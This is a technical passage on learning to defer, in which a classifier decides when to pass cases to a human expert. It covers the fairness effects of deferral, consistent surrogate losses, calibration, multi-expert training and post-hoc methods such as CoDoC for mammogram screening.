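Mozannar and Sontag found that choosing between a classifier and a simulated expert by comparing their confidence can widen the gap in false-positive rates between groups. They used 24,783 tweets that people had labelled as hate speech, offensive language or neither, and compared tweets in African-American English, as identified by a language model, with all the others. A false positive was a harmless tweet flagged as hateful or offensive. The gap was 0.226 for the classifier and 0.03 for the expert, which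 was simulated to be equally accurate on both groups. It was 0.449 for the system that chose between them, about twice the classifier's.

The deferral rule selects which of each party's errors remain, so the combined gap is not an average of the two. The rule may send one group's likely false alarms to the expert and leave the other group's with the classifier. The effect can also go the other way. With a second simulated expert, who was less accurate on tweets that were not in African-American English, the system's gap was 0.151. This system was fairer, even though the second expert's own gap, 0.084, was larger than the first's. Someone auditing the classifier and the expert separately would have predicted neither result.

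*Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (2020) showed that abstention alone can widen differences in accuracy between groups when a model answers only the cases it is sure of. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) attributes this to uncertainty concentrated in under-represented groups, and adds that accuracy may even fall for the groups the model already served worst.

One remedy is to put a limit on the gap into the deferral rule itself. Charusaie and Samadi (2024), in *A Unifying Post-Processing Framework for Multi-Objective Learn-to-Defer Problems*, worked out the best rule under several such limits. Take loan applications, where $Y=1$ means that the applicant would repay, and suppose that approval rates in groups 1 and 0 may differ only by a set amount. The system computes three scores and chooses the highest:

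$$\begin{aligned}
\text{refuse:}\quad & \Pr(Y=0\mid x)\\
\text{approve:}\quad & \Pr(Y=1\mid x)-k\,s\\
\text{defer:}\quad & \Pr(M=Y\mid x)-k\,s\,\Pr(M=1\mid x)
\end{aligned}$$

Here $s$ is $1$ divided by group 1's share of applicants for an applicant in group 1, and $-1$ divided by group 0's share for an applicant in group 0. The number $k$ sets how strongly the rule enforces the limit. If group 1 has the higher approval rate, the developer raises $k$ from zero, which makes approval harder in group 1 and easier in group 0, until the gap in approval rates is within the limit. With $k=0$, the rule is the ordinary comparison of probabilities.

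The last line requires the system to estimate how likely the loan officer is to approve the application, in addition to how likely the officer is to be right. The limit also affects which applications the classifier itself should approve, so a developer cannot make the classifier fair first and add the deferral rule afterwards. Charusaie and Samadi point out that a fair classifier and a fair expert can together make an unfair system. They tested their method on records of 7,214 criminal defendants, using real people's predictions of reoffending for 1,000 of them. The method produced smaller gaps between white and non-white defendants than two earlier methods, though it was not necessarily more accurate when the gap did not matter.

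These formulas require the system to know each person's group. Zhang, Masroor and colleagues (2026), in *People-Centred Medical Image Analysis via Fairness-Aware Human-AI Cooperation*, make the same criticism of Madras and colleagues' method, which adds a penalty for unequal false-positive and false-negative rates to the training objective. Hospitals may not know a patient's group when they make a decision, so Zhang and colleagues use group labels only in training. They train a separate model for each group, and another network uses only the image to choose among these models and the clinician.

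On images of skin lesions, with men and women as the groups, their system scored 97.2 on a measure that rises with accuracy and falls with differences between groups, averaged over all levels of coverage. Their version of the method with the penalty scored 93.6, and a standard deferral method without a fairness term scored 90.6. Fairer deferral may not account for the whole improvement, because the new system can also combine a clinician's answer with the models'. The clinicians were simulated, and their errors were equally likely on easy and hard images. Real clinicians may err more often on the patients the model gets wrong, which would limit how much deferral could narrow the gap between groups.

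Many deferral methods still include no such protection. *Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* states that its method has no explicit fairness constraint. It also notes that the pattern of deferrals could compromise privacy, for example by revealing loan applicants' demographic characteristics.

Uneven deferral can also change how well the expert performs. *Too Much of the Same* (Pesenti, Teso and colleagues, 2026) examined chest X-rays. Only about 3% of the training images showed a collapsed lung. When a system that compared confidence deferred about 10% of all images, it deferred 46% of those with a collapsed lung. That may be sensible if these images are hard for the model, but it gives the expert a very different mix of cases than in the clinic.

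To test whether the mix of deferred cases affects accuracy, Pesenti and colleagues asked 226 people to each classify 150 deferred galaxy images as smooth or non-smooth. People who received mostly smooth galaxies were less accurate on those than people who received a more balanced set, and the same was true for non-smooth galaxies. Further analysis suggested that they expected a more even mix and began to doubt correct answers when the same answer kept coming up. The best rule treats $\Pr(M=Y\mid x)$ as a fixed property of the expert and the case, but in this experiment it also depended on which other cases the expert received.

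## Training the classifier and the deferral rule together

The two-model method trains its classifier as if it had to answer every case. But once the system in the example of 1,000 cases defers type B, the classifier's 70% accuracy on that type no longer affects the system's results. Suppose a developer retrains the classifier so that its accuracy falls to 40% on type B but rises from 98% to 99% on type A and from 60% to 65% on type C. With the person still handling type B, the system gets 693 + 180 + 65 = 938 cases right instead of 926, even though the classifier's own accuracy across all cases drops from 88.6% to 83.8%.

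A classifier with enough capacity and data doesn't face this trade-off, because it can improve on types A and C without giving up type B. Mozannar and Sontag describe a case where the trade-off does arise, because the classifier can only separate the two labels with a straight line. Their data fall into two groups, and the expert labels the larger one perfectly. In one part of the larger group, only a complicated curve would separate the labels, and in the other part, the model's inputs can't separate them at all. In the smaller group, a straight line is enough. A classifier trained on its own is fitted to make the fewest errors over both groups, and the resulting line will probably do badly on each. In the best pair, the deferral rule uses one line to divide the groups and sends the larger group to the expert, and the classifier uses another line to separate the labels within the smaller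 group.

Finding such a pair means adjusting the classifier and the deferral rule at the same time. Training can't minimise the number of errors directly, because a tiny change in a network's weights usually changes no decisions. The error count then stays the same, so it can't be used to work out which way to adjust the weights. Developers instead minimise a *surrogate loss*, a smooth function that stands in for the error count. Much of the research on learning to defer since 2018 has been about which surrogate to use.

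### The mixture loss

The method of Madras and colleagues gives the model two outputs, its prediction and a probability of deferral $\pi(x)$. The loss on a case is a weighted average of the model's loss and the person's:

$$(1-\pi(x))\,\ell_{\text{model}}+\pi(x)\,\ell_{\text{person}}.$$

If the person tends to do better than the model on cases like $x$, raising $\pi(x)$ lowers the loss. During training, the method defers each case at random with probability $\pi(x)$, using a smooth approximation of the random draw so that the weights can still adjust gradually. After training, the system defers whenever $\pi(x)$ is above one half.

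Mozannar and Sontag extended this loss to more than two labels. In their version, the model's loss is $-\log$ of the probability it gave to the true label, and the person's loss is 1 for a wrong answer and 0 for a right one. These losses are on different scales. Suppose the labels of a case have true probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, and the classifier has learned them exactly. It is right 70% of the time, but its expected loss is 0.80. A person who is right 40% of the time has an expected loss of 0.60, so the mixture loss favours deferring to the person.

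In practice the method failed in the opposite direction and learned never to defer on the CIFAR-10 photographs. A large network can memorise its training images, which drives its loss on them towards zero while the simulated expert's loss stays the same. As the network memorised more, there was less reason to defer. Its accuracy on held-out images was still improving, so the usual check for overfitting gave no reason to stop training.

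### Deferral as an extra class

Mozannar and Sontag's own loss, from 2020, treats deferral as one more label. A network for $K$ labels gets $K+1$ outputs, and a softmax turns them into probabilities $p_1,\dots,p_K$ and $p_\perp$ that add up to 1. The symbol $\perp$ stands for "defer". The system takes whichever option has the highest probability. On a training case with true label $y$ and expert answer $m$, the loss is

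$$-\log p_y-\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,\log p_\perp,$$

where $\mathbf{1}[m=y]$ is 1 if the expert was right and 0 otherwise. When the expert was wrong, only the first term remains, which is the ordinary loss for training a classifier. When the expert was right, the loss also falls as $p_\perp$ rises. The two terms then compete, because probability that goes to deferral can't go to the label.

To see why this leads to the right decisions, consider all the cases that look like some input $x$. Write $\eta_y$ for the chance that the true label is $y$, and $a$ for the chance that the expert is right. The expected loss is

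$$-\sum_{y}\eta_y\log p_y-a\log p_\perp .$$

At the minimum, moving a little probability from one output to another can't help. Raising $p_y$ slightly reduces the loss at a rate of $\eta_y/p_y$, and raising $p_\perp$ reduces it at a rate of $a/p_\perp$, so all these ratios must be equal. If their common value is $\lambda$, then $p_y=\eta_y/\lambda$ and $p_\perp=a/\lambda$. The outputs add up to 1, the $\eta_y$ also add up to 1, and so $\lambda=1+a$:

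$$p_y=\frac{\eta_y}{1+a},\qquad p_\perp=\frac{a}{1+a}.$$

The earlier case had label probabilities of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. If the expert is right with probability 0.8, dividing all four probabilities by their sum, 1.8, gives 0.389, 0.111 and 0.056 for the labels and 0.444 for deferral, so the system defers. If the expert were right with probability 0.6, the sum would be 1.6. The first label would get 0.438 and deferral 0.375, so the classifier would answer. Because every output has the same divisor, the largest output always belongs to the option most likely to be right, as the best deferral rule requires.

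A surrogate loss is *consistent* if minimising it also minimises the true system error, given unlimited data and a model that can take any form. Mozannar and Sontag introduced the first convex, consistent loss for learning to defer with more than two labels. Using it requires only adding one output to the classifier and changing the loss function.

Mozannar and Sontag compared joint training with the two-model method, which trains its networks separately, on CIFAR-10. They simulated an expert who was perfect on some of the ten classes and guessed on the rest. With all 50,000 training images, joint training was about 1 percentage point more accurate, averaged over experts who knew between one and ten classes. With only 2,000 images and an expert who knew five classes, joint training reached 70.12% accuracy, compared with 62.33% for separate training. Mozannar and Sontag suggest that separate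 training needs more data because it has to fit two networks instead of one.

Mozannar and Sontag measured these gains against a deliberately weak classifier because they wanted to compare methods for a given model rather than reach the highest possible accuracy. The network was 90.47% accurate by itself, although networks of the same type could reach 96.2% with more careful training. A stronger network would have left less room for improvement.

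### Estimates above 100%

The formula for $p_\perp$ can be turned round to estimate how often the expert is right:

$$a=\frac{p_\perp}{1-p_\perp}.$$

In the worked case, this gives 0.444/0.556 = 0.8, the correct value. But the softmax can output $p_\perp$ above one half. If $p_\perp=0.6$ for some image after training, the formula gives 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 as the probability that the expert is right, which is impossible.

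Verma and Nalisnick (2022), in *Calibrated Learning to Defer with One-vs-All Classifiers*, trained a system on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert who was right 75% of the time on five classes and 20% on the other five. The estimate was above 1 for 39.4% of the test images. Even after they capped these estimates at 1, the estimated and actual accuracies differed by 7.58 percentage points on average. Using $p_\perp$ itself as the estimate gave errors above 30 points.

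Such an estimate can still lead to the right deferral decision, because the decision depends only on which output is largest. The error matters when someone uses the estimate itself. For example, a hospital might want to know how risky its deferred cases are, and a system that reports the expert as certain to be correct, when the real probability is 75%, hides that risk.

Their remedy replaces the softmax with $K+1$ separate yes-or-no questions, such as "is this a cat?" and "will the expert be right?". Each answer is a probability between 0 and 1, and the answers need not add up to anything. If $q_k$ is the probability for label $k$ and $q_\perp$ the probability that the expert is right, the usual form of this *one-vs-all* loss is

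$$-\log q_y-\sum_{k\neq y}\log(1-q_k)-\begin{cases}\log q_\perp & \text{if the expert was right}\\ \log(1-q_\perp) & \text{if the expert was wrong.}\end{cases}$$

In the worked case, the ideal outputs are 0.7, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.8. The loss is also consistent. On the CIFAR-10 test, it reduced the average calibration error to 3.01 points. On tasks that included classifying hate speech, galaxies and skin lesions, models trained with it were about as accurate as those trained with the softmax loss, or more accurate.

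The drawback of one-vs-all classifiers is that the label probabilities no longer have to add up to 1. An imperfectly trained network may give both "cat" and "dog" a probability above 0.5, which makes the comparison with the expert less reliable. Verma and Nalisnick also warn that one-vs-all classifiers may do worse when data are scarce or some classes are rare.

### Classifiers that learn too little

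Both losses can leave the classifier *underfitted*, meaning that it learns less from its data than it could. One cause is a penalty for consulting the expert. Mozannar and Sontag's general loss gives each possible output a weight equal to the largest penalty for any output minus that output's own penalty. Suppose there are 100 labels, consulting the expert adds a penalty of 0.1, and the expert is wrong about some training case. The penalty is then 1.1 for deferring, 1 for a wrong label and 0 for the true label. The true label therefore gets a weight of 1.1, while the 99 wrong labels get 0.1 each, or 9.9 in total. Minimising the loss on this case gives the true label a probability of only 10%. That is still the highest of the hundred, but a network learning from limited data can more easily confuse it with another label.

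*When More Experts Hurt* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) credits Narasimhan and colleagues with finding this problem in 2022. Narasimhan's group proposed adjusting deferral after the classifier is trained. In 2024, some of the 2026 team proposed a loss that removes the unwanted weights during training.

Liu and colleagues then showed that with more than one expert, the classifier can underfit even when consultations are free. The usual extension of the softmax loss adds one reward for every expert who is right, so the divisor in the formula for $p_y$ is 1 plus the sum of all the experts' chances of being right. With ten experts who are each right 80% of the time, the divisor in the worked case is 9, and the two most likely labels get 0.078 and 0.022, compared with 0.389 and 0.111 with one expert. The best decision is the same, but the gap between the two labels, which the network has to learn,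 is a fifth as large.

They tested this on ImageNet photographs with simulated experts on dogs. Each expert was best at five breeds of its own, so every new expert added knowledge. System error still rose as the number of experts grew from four to twenty, from 42.7% to 48.0% under the softmax loss and from 45.8% to 66.6% under the one-vs-all loss. Error also rose with answers from real experts. On the MiceBone image set, it was 15.2% with two experts and 16.7% with eight under the softmax loss.

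Their fix, *PiCCE* (Pick the Confident and Correct Expert), rewards only the correct expert with the highest current score on each training case. This keeps the divisor at 2 or below. With PiCCE and the softmax loss, error on the dog task fell slightly as experts were added, from 42.1% to 41.3%, and error on MiceBone fell from 15.2% to 13.4%.

*Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (Montreuil, Carlier and colleagues, 2026) points out a side effect of this repair. An expert who was right but did not have the highest score gets no reward, and the softmax pushes that expert's score down. An expert who starts slightly ahead can therefore stay ahead for no good reason. In a simulated test with a specialist in a rare kind of case, PiCCE never chose the specialist for those cases, while a loss that scored each expert separately chose the specialist 99.4% of the time.

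### When the model cannot take any form

The softmax loss's consistency guarantee assumes a model that can take any form, so it doesn't cover the straight-line classifier at the start of this section. When Mozannar and Sontag simulated the two-group problem on 200 random data sets, the softmax loss did no better than separate training. It improved on separate training, by 6.4 points on average, only after they removed the label term for every case the expert got right. That change stops the classifier from fitting cases it will never have to answer, but it also makes the loss inconsistent.

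The softmax loss can be high even when the system is right to defer. Suppose the network gives a probability of 0.98 to deferral and 0.01 to the true label on a training case that the expert gets right. The system defers and makes no error, but the loss is 4.63, almost all of it from the label term. If the network split its probability evenly between deferral and the true label, the loss would be only 1.39. Training therefore keeps pushing the classifier to fit cases that the expert already handles.

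Mozannar, Lang and colleagues (2023), in *Who Should Predict?*, proposed a loss without this pull:

$$-2\log\big(p_y+\mathbf{1}[m=y]\,p_\perp\big).$$

When the expert is right, this loss depends only on the sum of the two probabilities. In the example the sum is 0.99 and the loss is 0.02, and the loss would be zero for any two probabilities that add up to 1. The classifier therefore has to learn the label only when the expert is wrong.

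This *realizable surrogate* is *realizable-consistent* for linear models and common kinds of neural network. This means that if some classifier and deferral rule in one of these families make no errors together, minimising the loss within that family finds a pair that makes no errors. The guarantee doesn't apply when every pair in the family makes some errors, as is usual with real data.

A guarantee about the minimum also doesn't provide a way to reach it. Mozannar and colleagues proved that for linear classifiers and deferral rules, even when a perfect pair exists, no efficient algorithm can reliably find a pair with an error rate slightly below one half. The proof assumes that NP and RP, two classes of computational problem, are different, as most computer scientists believe. Without deferral, an efficient algorithm can find a perfect linear classifier when one exists.

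The proof uses an expert who always answers "no", so the system answers "yes" only when a case is on the "answer" side of the deferral line and the "yes" side of the classifier's line. Learning to defer to this expert amounts to learning a region bounded by two lines, which was already known to be hard. The realizable surrogate avoids this difficulty only in practice. It isn't convex, so training could settle on a poor solution, but in Mozannar and colleagues' linear tests it reached zero training error when a perfect pair existed.

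For smaller problems, they also gave an exact algorithm, which minimises the number of training errors itself. For each training case $i$, let $r_i$ be 1 if the system defers, and let $t_i$ be 1 if the classifier is wrong. The classifier's contribution to the error count is $(1-r_i)\,t_i$, a product that is awkward for standard optimisation software. But since both numbers are 0 or 1, the product equals $\max(0,\,t_i-r_i)$. The problem then becomes

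$$\text{minimise}\ \sum_i\Big(\phi_i+r_i\,\mathbf{1}[m_i\neq y_i]\Big)\quad\text{with}\quad \phi_i\ge t_i-r_i,\quad \phi_i\ge 0,$$

along with linear conditions that tie $r_i$ and $t_i$ to the positions of the two lines. This is a *mixed-integer linear program*, a type of problem that commercial solvers handle well at moderate size. A developer can add a limit on the share of deferred cases, or a requirement of equal error rates across groups, with one more line.

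In a simulated task with 1,000 training cases and some noise, the best possible error rate was 7.5%. The exact algorithm had an error rate of 11.2%, compared with 17.8% for the realizable surrogate and 21.4% for the softmax loss. On data that a linear classifier and deferral rule could handle without error, the realizable surrogate was 97.9% accurate, compared with 91.8% for separate training and 89.1% for the softmax loss. The older mixture loss, which is also realizable-consistent, was 99.2% accurate on the same data. But on CIFAR-10 with a simulated expert, it was only 55.0% accurate, compared with 79.5% for the realizable surrogate, so realizable consistency alone doesn't make a loss useful.

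Mozannar and colleagues did not know whether their loss was also consistent in the original sense, and left finding a loss with both properties as an open problem. *Realizable $H$-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) solved it for a single expert with a family of losses that have both. Mao, Mohri and Zhong (2025) extended the result to several experts, and *Bayes-Consistent Losses for Adaptive Inference in Classification* (2026) describes its consistency analysis as the most general so far for learning to defer.

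The practical gains from this theory have been small. Mao and colleagues tested their new loss on four image sets with two simulated experts, and it improved accuracy by 0.2 to 0.5 points over the better of two earlier losses. It could also send far more cases to the experts. On photographs of house numbers, accuracy rose from 95.9% to 96.1%, but the experts handled 73% of the cases, compared with 35% and 21% under the earlier losses. Few services would ask human experts to do that much more work for a gain of 0.2 points.

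### Joint against separate training

Mozannar and colleagues ran the broadest comparison that uses labels from human annotators, testing the main methods on nine tasks. The table gives system accuracy in per cent.

| Task | Confidence threshold | Separate training | Softmax loss | Realizable surrogate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Predicting reoffending | 67.8 | 67.7 | 66.8 | 67.0 |
| CIFAR-10 photographs | 96.6 | 96.8 | 96.0 | 96.9 |
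| Hate speech | 92.6 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 92.4 |
| ImageNet photographs, noise level 80 | 91.0 | 90.8 | 90.8 | 91.2 |
| The same, noise level 95 | 87.5 | 86.8 | 87.2 | 86.5 |
| The same, noise level 110 | 80.9 | 79.2 | 79.1 | 80.2 |
| The same, noise level 125 | 75.6 | 74.3 | 70.7 | 75.5 |
| Chest X-rays, collapsed lung | 97.2 | 97.8 | 96.3 | 97.6 |
| Chest X-rays, airspace opacity | 89.9 | 90.5 | 90.6 | 91.3 |
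| Average | 86.6 | 86.2 | 85.4 | 86.5 |

The 2020 softmax loss did worse than separate training on six of the nine tasks and better on two. The realizable surrogate beat separate training on six, but by only 0.3 points on average. The plain threshold did as well as any of these methods. Each method ran on five random splits, so differences of a few tenths of a point may be chance. No difference between methods came close to the gap of nearly eight points in the test with 2,000 images.

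Mozannar and colleagues similarly advise developers to start by training separately and comparing confidences, because this often works well. They suggest the exact algorithm when data are limited and a linear model is suitable. They suggest the realizable surrogate more broadly, especially when the model has to be small.

Theory supports the link with model size. For tasks with two labels, Charusaie and colleagues bounded how much separate training can lose. Their bounds use the *VC dimension* of a family of models, the largest number of points that the family can label in every possible way. For straight lines in a plane it is 3. If the classifiers have dimension $d_h$ and the deferral rules $d_r$, then for some data and some expert, separate training is worse than joint training by at least $1/(d_h+1)$. For the best families with those dimensions, the loss is at most $d_r/d_h$. With straight-line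 classifiers, the loss can therefore reach at least 25 percentage points. With the best families of classifiers of dimension 1,000 and deferral rules of dimension 3, the worst-case loss is between 0.1 and 0.3 points. In an experiment on CIFAR-10, the advantage of joint training also shrank as the classifier grew.

Joint training also does worse than separate training when few cases have an expert's answer. A hospital may have 100,000 X-rays with a confirmed diagnosis but only 2,000 that a particular radiologist has read. Separate training can use all the X-rays to train the classifier and the 2,000 to estimate the radiologist's accuracy, but joint training in its basic form can use only the 2,000. Charusaie and colleagues found that separate training was more accurate in this situation. Training the classifier on all the data first and then continuing jointly helped, but it was still less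 accurate than separate training when expert answers were scarce.

Another option is to fill in the missing answers. Mozannar and Sontag had 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with answers from crowd workers and 50,000 without. They trained a model to predict when a typical worker would be wrong, applied it to the 50,000 images, and then trained jointly on everything. The system was 96.3% accurate, compared with 95.1% for separate training and 95.2% for the workers alone. But the classifier answered only 52% of the images, compared with 79% under separate training, so the workers had to answer more than twice as many. In the 2023 comparison, which started from an already trained network, separate training did better than the softmax loss on the same kind of images, with 96.8% accuracy compared with 96.0%.

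Systems trained with several of the newer losses are less accurate than a classifier with no experts, at least when there are many experts. Montreuil and colleagues trained systems on CIFAR-10 with eight simulated experts whose knowledge largely overlapped. The classifier alone was 91.0% accurate. PiCCE reached 85.8%, and the asymmetric softmax was within a fraction of a point of that. The asymmetric softmax is a loss by Cao and colleagues that keeps the estimates of expert accuracy below 1 and makes the label probabilities add up to 1. With 32 experts, its accuracy fell to 78.3%. The 2025 loss of Mao and colleagues, which had the best accuracy in their own tests, got 70.3%, with a classifier that did little better than guessing. That loss hardly changes the weights when the network gives every correct option a low probability, so a bad start is hard to correct.

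Montreuil and colleagues attribute these failures to making labels and experts compete in a single set of scores. They instead use one softmax for the labels and a separate yes-or-no output for each expert. The loss is the sum of the ordinary losses for these outputs, and the system picks the option with the highest estimated chance of being right. This method reached 91.8% with eight experts and 91.9% with 32, and it was the only one they tested that beat the classifier alone on every real data set. The overlapping experts made the test severe, and scores compete much less in a system with one expert.

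This is close to separate training, except that the classifier and the estimates of expert accuracy can share most of a network and are learned at the same time. The label part of the loss contains no information about the experts, so it doesn't steer the classifier towards cases where the experts are weak. On the two-group problem, training a straight-line classifier this way would still fit one line to both groups.

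## Adding a deferral rule to a finished model

Joint training changes the classifier's weights, which many people who use a classifier cannot do. A hospital that buys a diagnostic system often gets a "locked" one, whose weights it can't change. Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues (2022), in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis via complementarity-driven deferral*, attribute this to regulation, intellectual property, limits on data sharing and engineering. Users of large language models usually can't retrain the model either, because the developer keeps the weights or because retraining would cost too much. Post-hoc deferral leaves the model as it is and fits only the rule for when to use its answer.

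With the classifier $h$ fixed, the expert has to beat what $h$ actually achieves, which may be less than the inputs allow. If each consultation costs $c$, the best rule defers when

$$\Pr(M=Y\mid x)-\Pr(h(x)=Y\mid x)\;\ge\;c.$$

The left-hand side is the benefit of deferring. Post-hoc methods differ mainly in how they estimate it.

### The recipe

The developer starts with cases that the model did not see in training and collects the model's output, the expert's answer and the true label for each. A network is usually much more accurate on its training cases, so using them would make deferral look pointless.

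The next step is to fit a function that predicts the benefit of deferring, using only information available before the expert answers. The simplest version gives each case a target of 1 if only the expert was right, −1 if only the model was right, and 0 otherwise, and fits an ordinary regression to these targets. In the example of 1,000 cases, if errors overlap only by chance, 54 of the 200 type B cases get a 1 and 14 get a −1. The average target for type B is 0.20, which is the expert's 90% accuracy minus the model's 70%. For types A and C, the averages are −0.03 and −0.05.

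The function can take the original image as input, or only the model's output. For a language model, the input could be its stated confidence or how often its repeated answers agree.

Finally, the developer chooses a threshold, which can be the cost of a consultation or, as with abstention, the cut-off that gives the desired share of deferrals on recent cases. The developer can change that share later by moving the cut-off, without retraining. *Learning to Defer with Scoring Functions* (Ponomarev, 2026) presents a method based on such a ranking by expected benefit. It outperformed earlier methods on CIFAR-10H, a set of 10,000 photographs labelled by 2,571 people.

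### Keeping the cost away from the classifier

When a model and its deferral rule are trained together, adding a penalty for consulting the expert causes underfitting. Narasimhan, Jitkrittum and colleagues proposed two ways to avoid this in *Post-hoc Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2022).

*Threshold correction* trains a network as if consultations were free. It uses the pairing of outputs that Montreuil and colleagues later applied to many experts: a softmax for the label probabilities $\pi_y(x)$ and a yes-or-no output for the expert's chance of error, $\epsilon(x)$. The system then defers when

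$$1-\max_y \pi_y(x)\;\ge\;\epsilon(x)+c.$$

The cost $c$ appears only in this comparison, so the developer can try different values without retraining the network. On type B, where the model errs 30% of the time and the person 10%, the system defers as long as $c$ is at most 0.20. With a purchased model, the developer can use the vendor's probabilities in place of $\pi_y$ and fit only $\epsilon$, but those probabilities have to be accurate. Narasimhan and colleagues proved that the loss exceeds the best possible by at most $(1+c)$ times the average error in the label probabilities, summed over labels, plus twice the average error in $\epsilon$.

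*Rejector training* skips the separate probabilities and learns which of the two is the better choice. The classifier stays frozen, and a new function $g$ learns from the loss

$$\mathbf{1}[h(x)\neq y]\,\log\big(1+e^{-g(x)}\big)+\big(\mathbf{1}[m\neq y]+c\big)\log\big(1+e^{g(x)}\big).$$

Mistakes by the classifier push $g$ up, while mistakes by the expert or a high deferral cost $c$ push it down. When the training loss is at its minimum, the logistic function $1/(1+e^{-g})$ equals the classifier's expected error divided by the sum of that error, the expert's expected error and $c$. The system defers when this fraction is above one half. For type B with $c=0.1$, the fraction is $0.3/(0.3+0.1+0.1)=0.6$, so the case goes to the person. With $c=0.25$, it drops to 0.46 and the model answers. With this method, changing $c$ requires a new $g$, but $g$ can be a small function.

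Narasimhan and colleagues tested threshold correction and rejector training on photographs. The experts were neural networks, each trained on only some of the classes, such as the dogs in ImageNet. Both methods outperformed the joint losses at most deferral rates, most clearly when the penalty for consulting an expert was high and the system deferred few cases. In that range, the jointly trained systems were significantly less accurate than the small model with no expert. Threshold correction did slightly better than rejector training on the photographs. Rejector training did better on artificial data with a linear classifier, because such a classifier cannot estimate label probabilities well.

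Deferring based on low confidence alone did badly once many cases went to specialists trained on only some of the classes, because their accuracy on the other classes was close to chance. It was far more competitive in another test where the expert had been trained on every class.

### Comparing where the model and the expert do well

*Density-Ratio Losses for Post-Hoc Learning to Defer* derives a deferral score by comparing two reweighted versions of the real mix of cases. One gives more weight to cases the model handles well, the other to cases the expert handles well, and neither moves too far from the original mix. The rule defers inputs that are more common in the expert's mix than in the model's.

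When the loss only counts errors, a right answer gets a weight of 1 and a wrong answer gets $e^{-1/\gamma}$, where the temperature $\gamma$ sets how much an error lowers the weight. With $\gamma=0.5$, a wrong answer gets about 0.135. The model's average weight on type B is then $0.7+0.3\times0.135=0.741$, and the person's is 0.914.

Nobody can compute these averages for a new case, since that would take the true label probabilities and the expert's answer. The method instead trains a small scorer on the held-out cases. Every case enters twice, once marked "model" with the model's weight and once marked "expert" with the expert's weight, and the scorer learns to tell the two apart. Its ideal output is the model's share of the combined weight:

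| Type | Model's average weight | Person's average weight | Score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.983 | 0.957 | 0.507 |
| B | 0.741 | 0.914 | 0.448 |
| C | 0.654 | 0.611 | 0.517 |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the system defers only type B cases, as it should. To defer a different share of cases, the developer only has to move the cut-off.

But this ranking isn't always the best one. Suppose that on another type of case the model is right 10% of the time and the person 20%. That type's score would be 0.418, so its cases would go to the person before type B's, even though each deferral gains only half as much as it would for type B. With the error count as the loss, the method has an exact consistency guarantee, but only for one fixed cost at a time. Any cost above zero requires different temperatures for the model and the expert, and changing a temperature means retraining the scorer.

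In the experiments, a single scorer still performed well across deferral rates. The tests used CIFAR-100 and small medical images, with other networks as experts, and some versions had wrong labels, rare classes or a specialised expert. The methods performed about equally on clean data. On the altered versions, the density-ratio losses usually came first or second, so their advantage is reliability more than peak accuracy. Plain regression on the targets of 1, 0 and −1 was the most competitive alternative and came first on two of the altered versions. However, it did badly on tissue images with a specialised expert, possibly because it overfitted, and one version of the density-ratio loss also lost accuracy there.

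### CoDoC: learning which scores to defer

Dvijotham and colleagues' system, *CoDoC* (Complementarity-Driven Deferral to Clinical Workflow), applies this approach to medical screening. For each past case, it needs only the diagnostic model's score between 0 and 1, the clinician's opinion, and the confirmed diagnosis, and it never uses the image. Dvijotham and Cemgil (2023), in *Developing reliable AI tools for healthcare*, say the system usually needs a few hundred examples and a single computer.

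CoDoC learns a set of score ranges. In the example, a single confidence threshold could not defer type B without also deferring type C. A rule with ranges can defer the type B cases, which score 0.70, and leave the type C cases, which score 0.60, with the model. This brings system accuracy to the full 92.6%. But if the model gave both types a score of 0.67, no rule based on the score could separate them, and the best option would be to defer all 300 cases, for an accuracy of 92.1%.

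Screening programmes care about two rates. *Sensitivity* is the share of people with the disease whom the system flags, and *specificity* is the share of people without it whom the system clears. The diagnostic model flags everyone with a score above some operating point $\theta$. CoDoC's designers choose a weight $\lambda$ for sensitivity, leaving $1-\lambda$ for specificity, and work out at each score $z$ whether the clinician or the model contributes more to the weighted total. Above $\theta$, where the model would flag the patient, the advantage of deferring is

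$$(1-\lambda)\,p(z,\text{clinician clears}\mid\text{healthy})-\lambda\,p(z,\text{clinician clears}\mid\text{ill}).$$

Deferral helps here if the clinician clears a healthy person and hurts if the clinician clears an ill one. Below $\theta$, where the model would clear the patient, the advantage is

$$\lambda\,p(z,\text{clinician flags}\mid\text{ill})-(1-\lambda)\,p(z,\text{clinician flags}\mid\text{healthy}).$$

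CoDoC defers wherever the advantage is positive. Suppose that in a narrow band of scores above $\theta$, clinicians clear 27 of every 1,000 healthy women in the programme and 2 of every 100 with cancer. With $\lambda=0.5$, the advantage of deferring is $0.5\times(0.027-0.020)=0.0035$, so clinicians decide these cases. With $\lambda=0.6$, missed cancers carry more weight and the advantage falls to −0.0012, so the model decides them. Typically, the model decides cases with very low or very high scores, and clinicians decide those in between.

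An earlier approach, threshold search, tries many pairs of cut-offs and keeps the pair that does best on past cases. With only a few dozen cancers in the data, many pairs tie, and some of them will do badly on new patients. CoDoC first smooths the four distributions in the formulas, replacing each past case with a small bump spread over nearby scores, so that the advantage crosses zero at definite points. It uses a separate validation set to choose how much to smooth. Smoothing made almost no difference on the large data sets, but it helped on a US mammography set with 26 cancers to learn from.

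#### Mammograms

The main test used mammograms from 25,856 women screened at two English centres between 2012 and 2015. Of these women, 414 had a confirmed cancer within 39 months. British programmes use double reading, in which two people read each mammogram and a third may settle disagreements. Dvijotham and colleagues fitted the deferral rule on 12,169 other cases, including 243 cancers, and used a further 48,586 to choose among versions of it. The table shows the versions of CoDoC tuned for specificity.

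| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity | Human reads per case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model alone | 64.9% | 93.9% | 0 |
| First reader alone | 62.7% | 92.8% | 1 |
| Double reading | 67.6% | 96.1% | 2.1 |
| CoDoC, deferring to the first reader | 64.4% | 96.5% | 0.15 |
| CoDoC, deferring to double reading | 68.3% | 96.9% | 0.7 |

When CoDoC deferred to double reading, it found as many cancers as double reading alone and cut the readers' workload by 66%. Dvijotham and colleagues report a 25% reduction in false positives, although the specificities in the table imply a reduction of about 20%, from 3.9% of healthy women to 3.1%. Recalls for further tests fell from 48 to 41 per 1,000 women.

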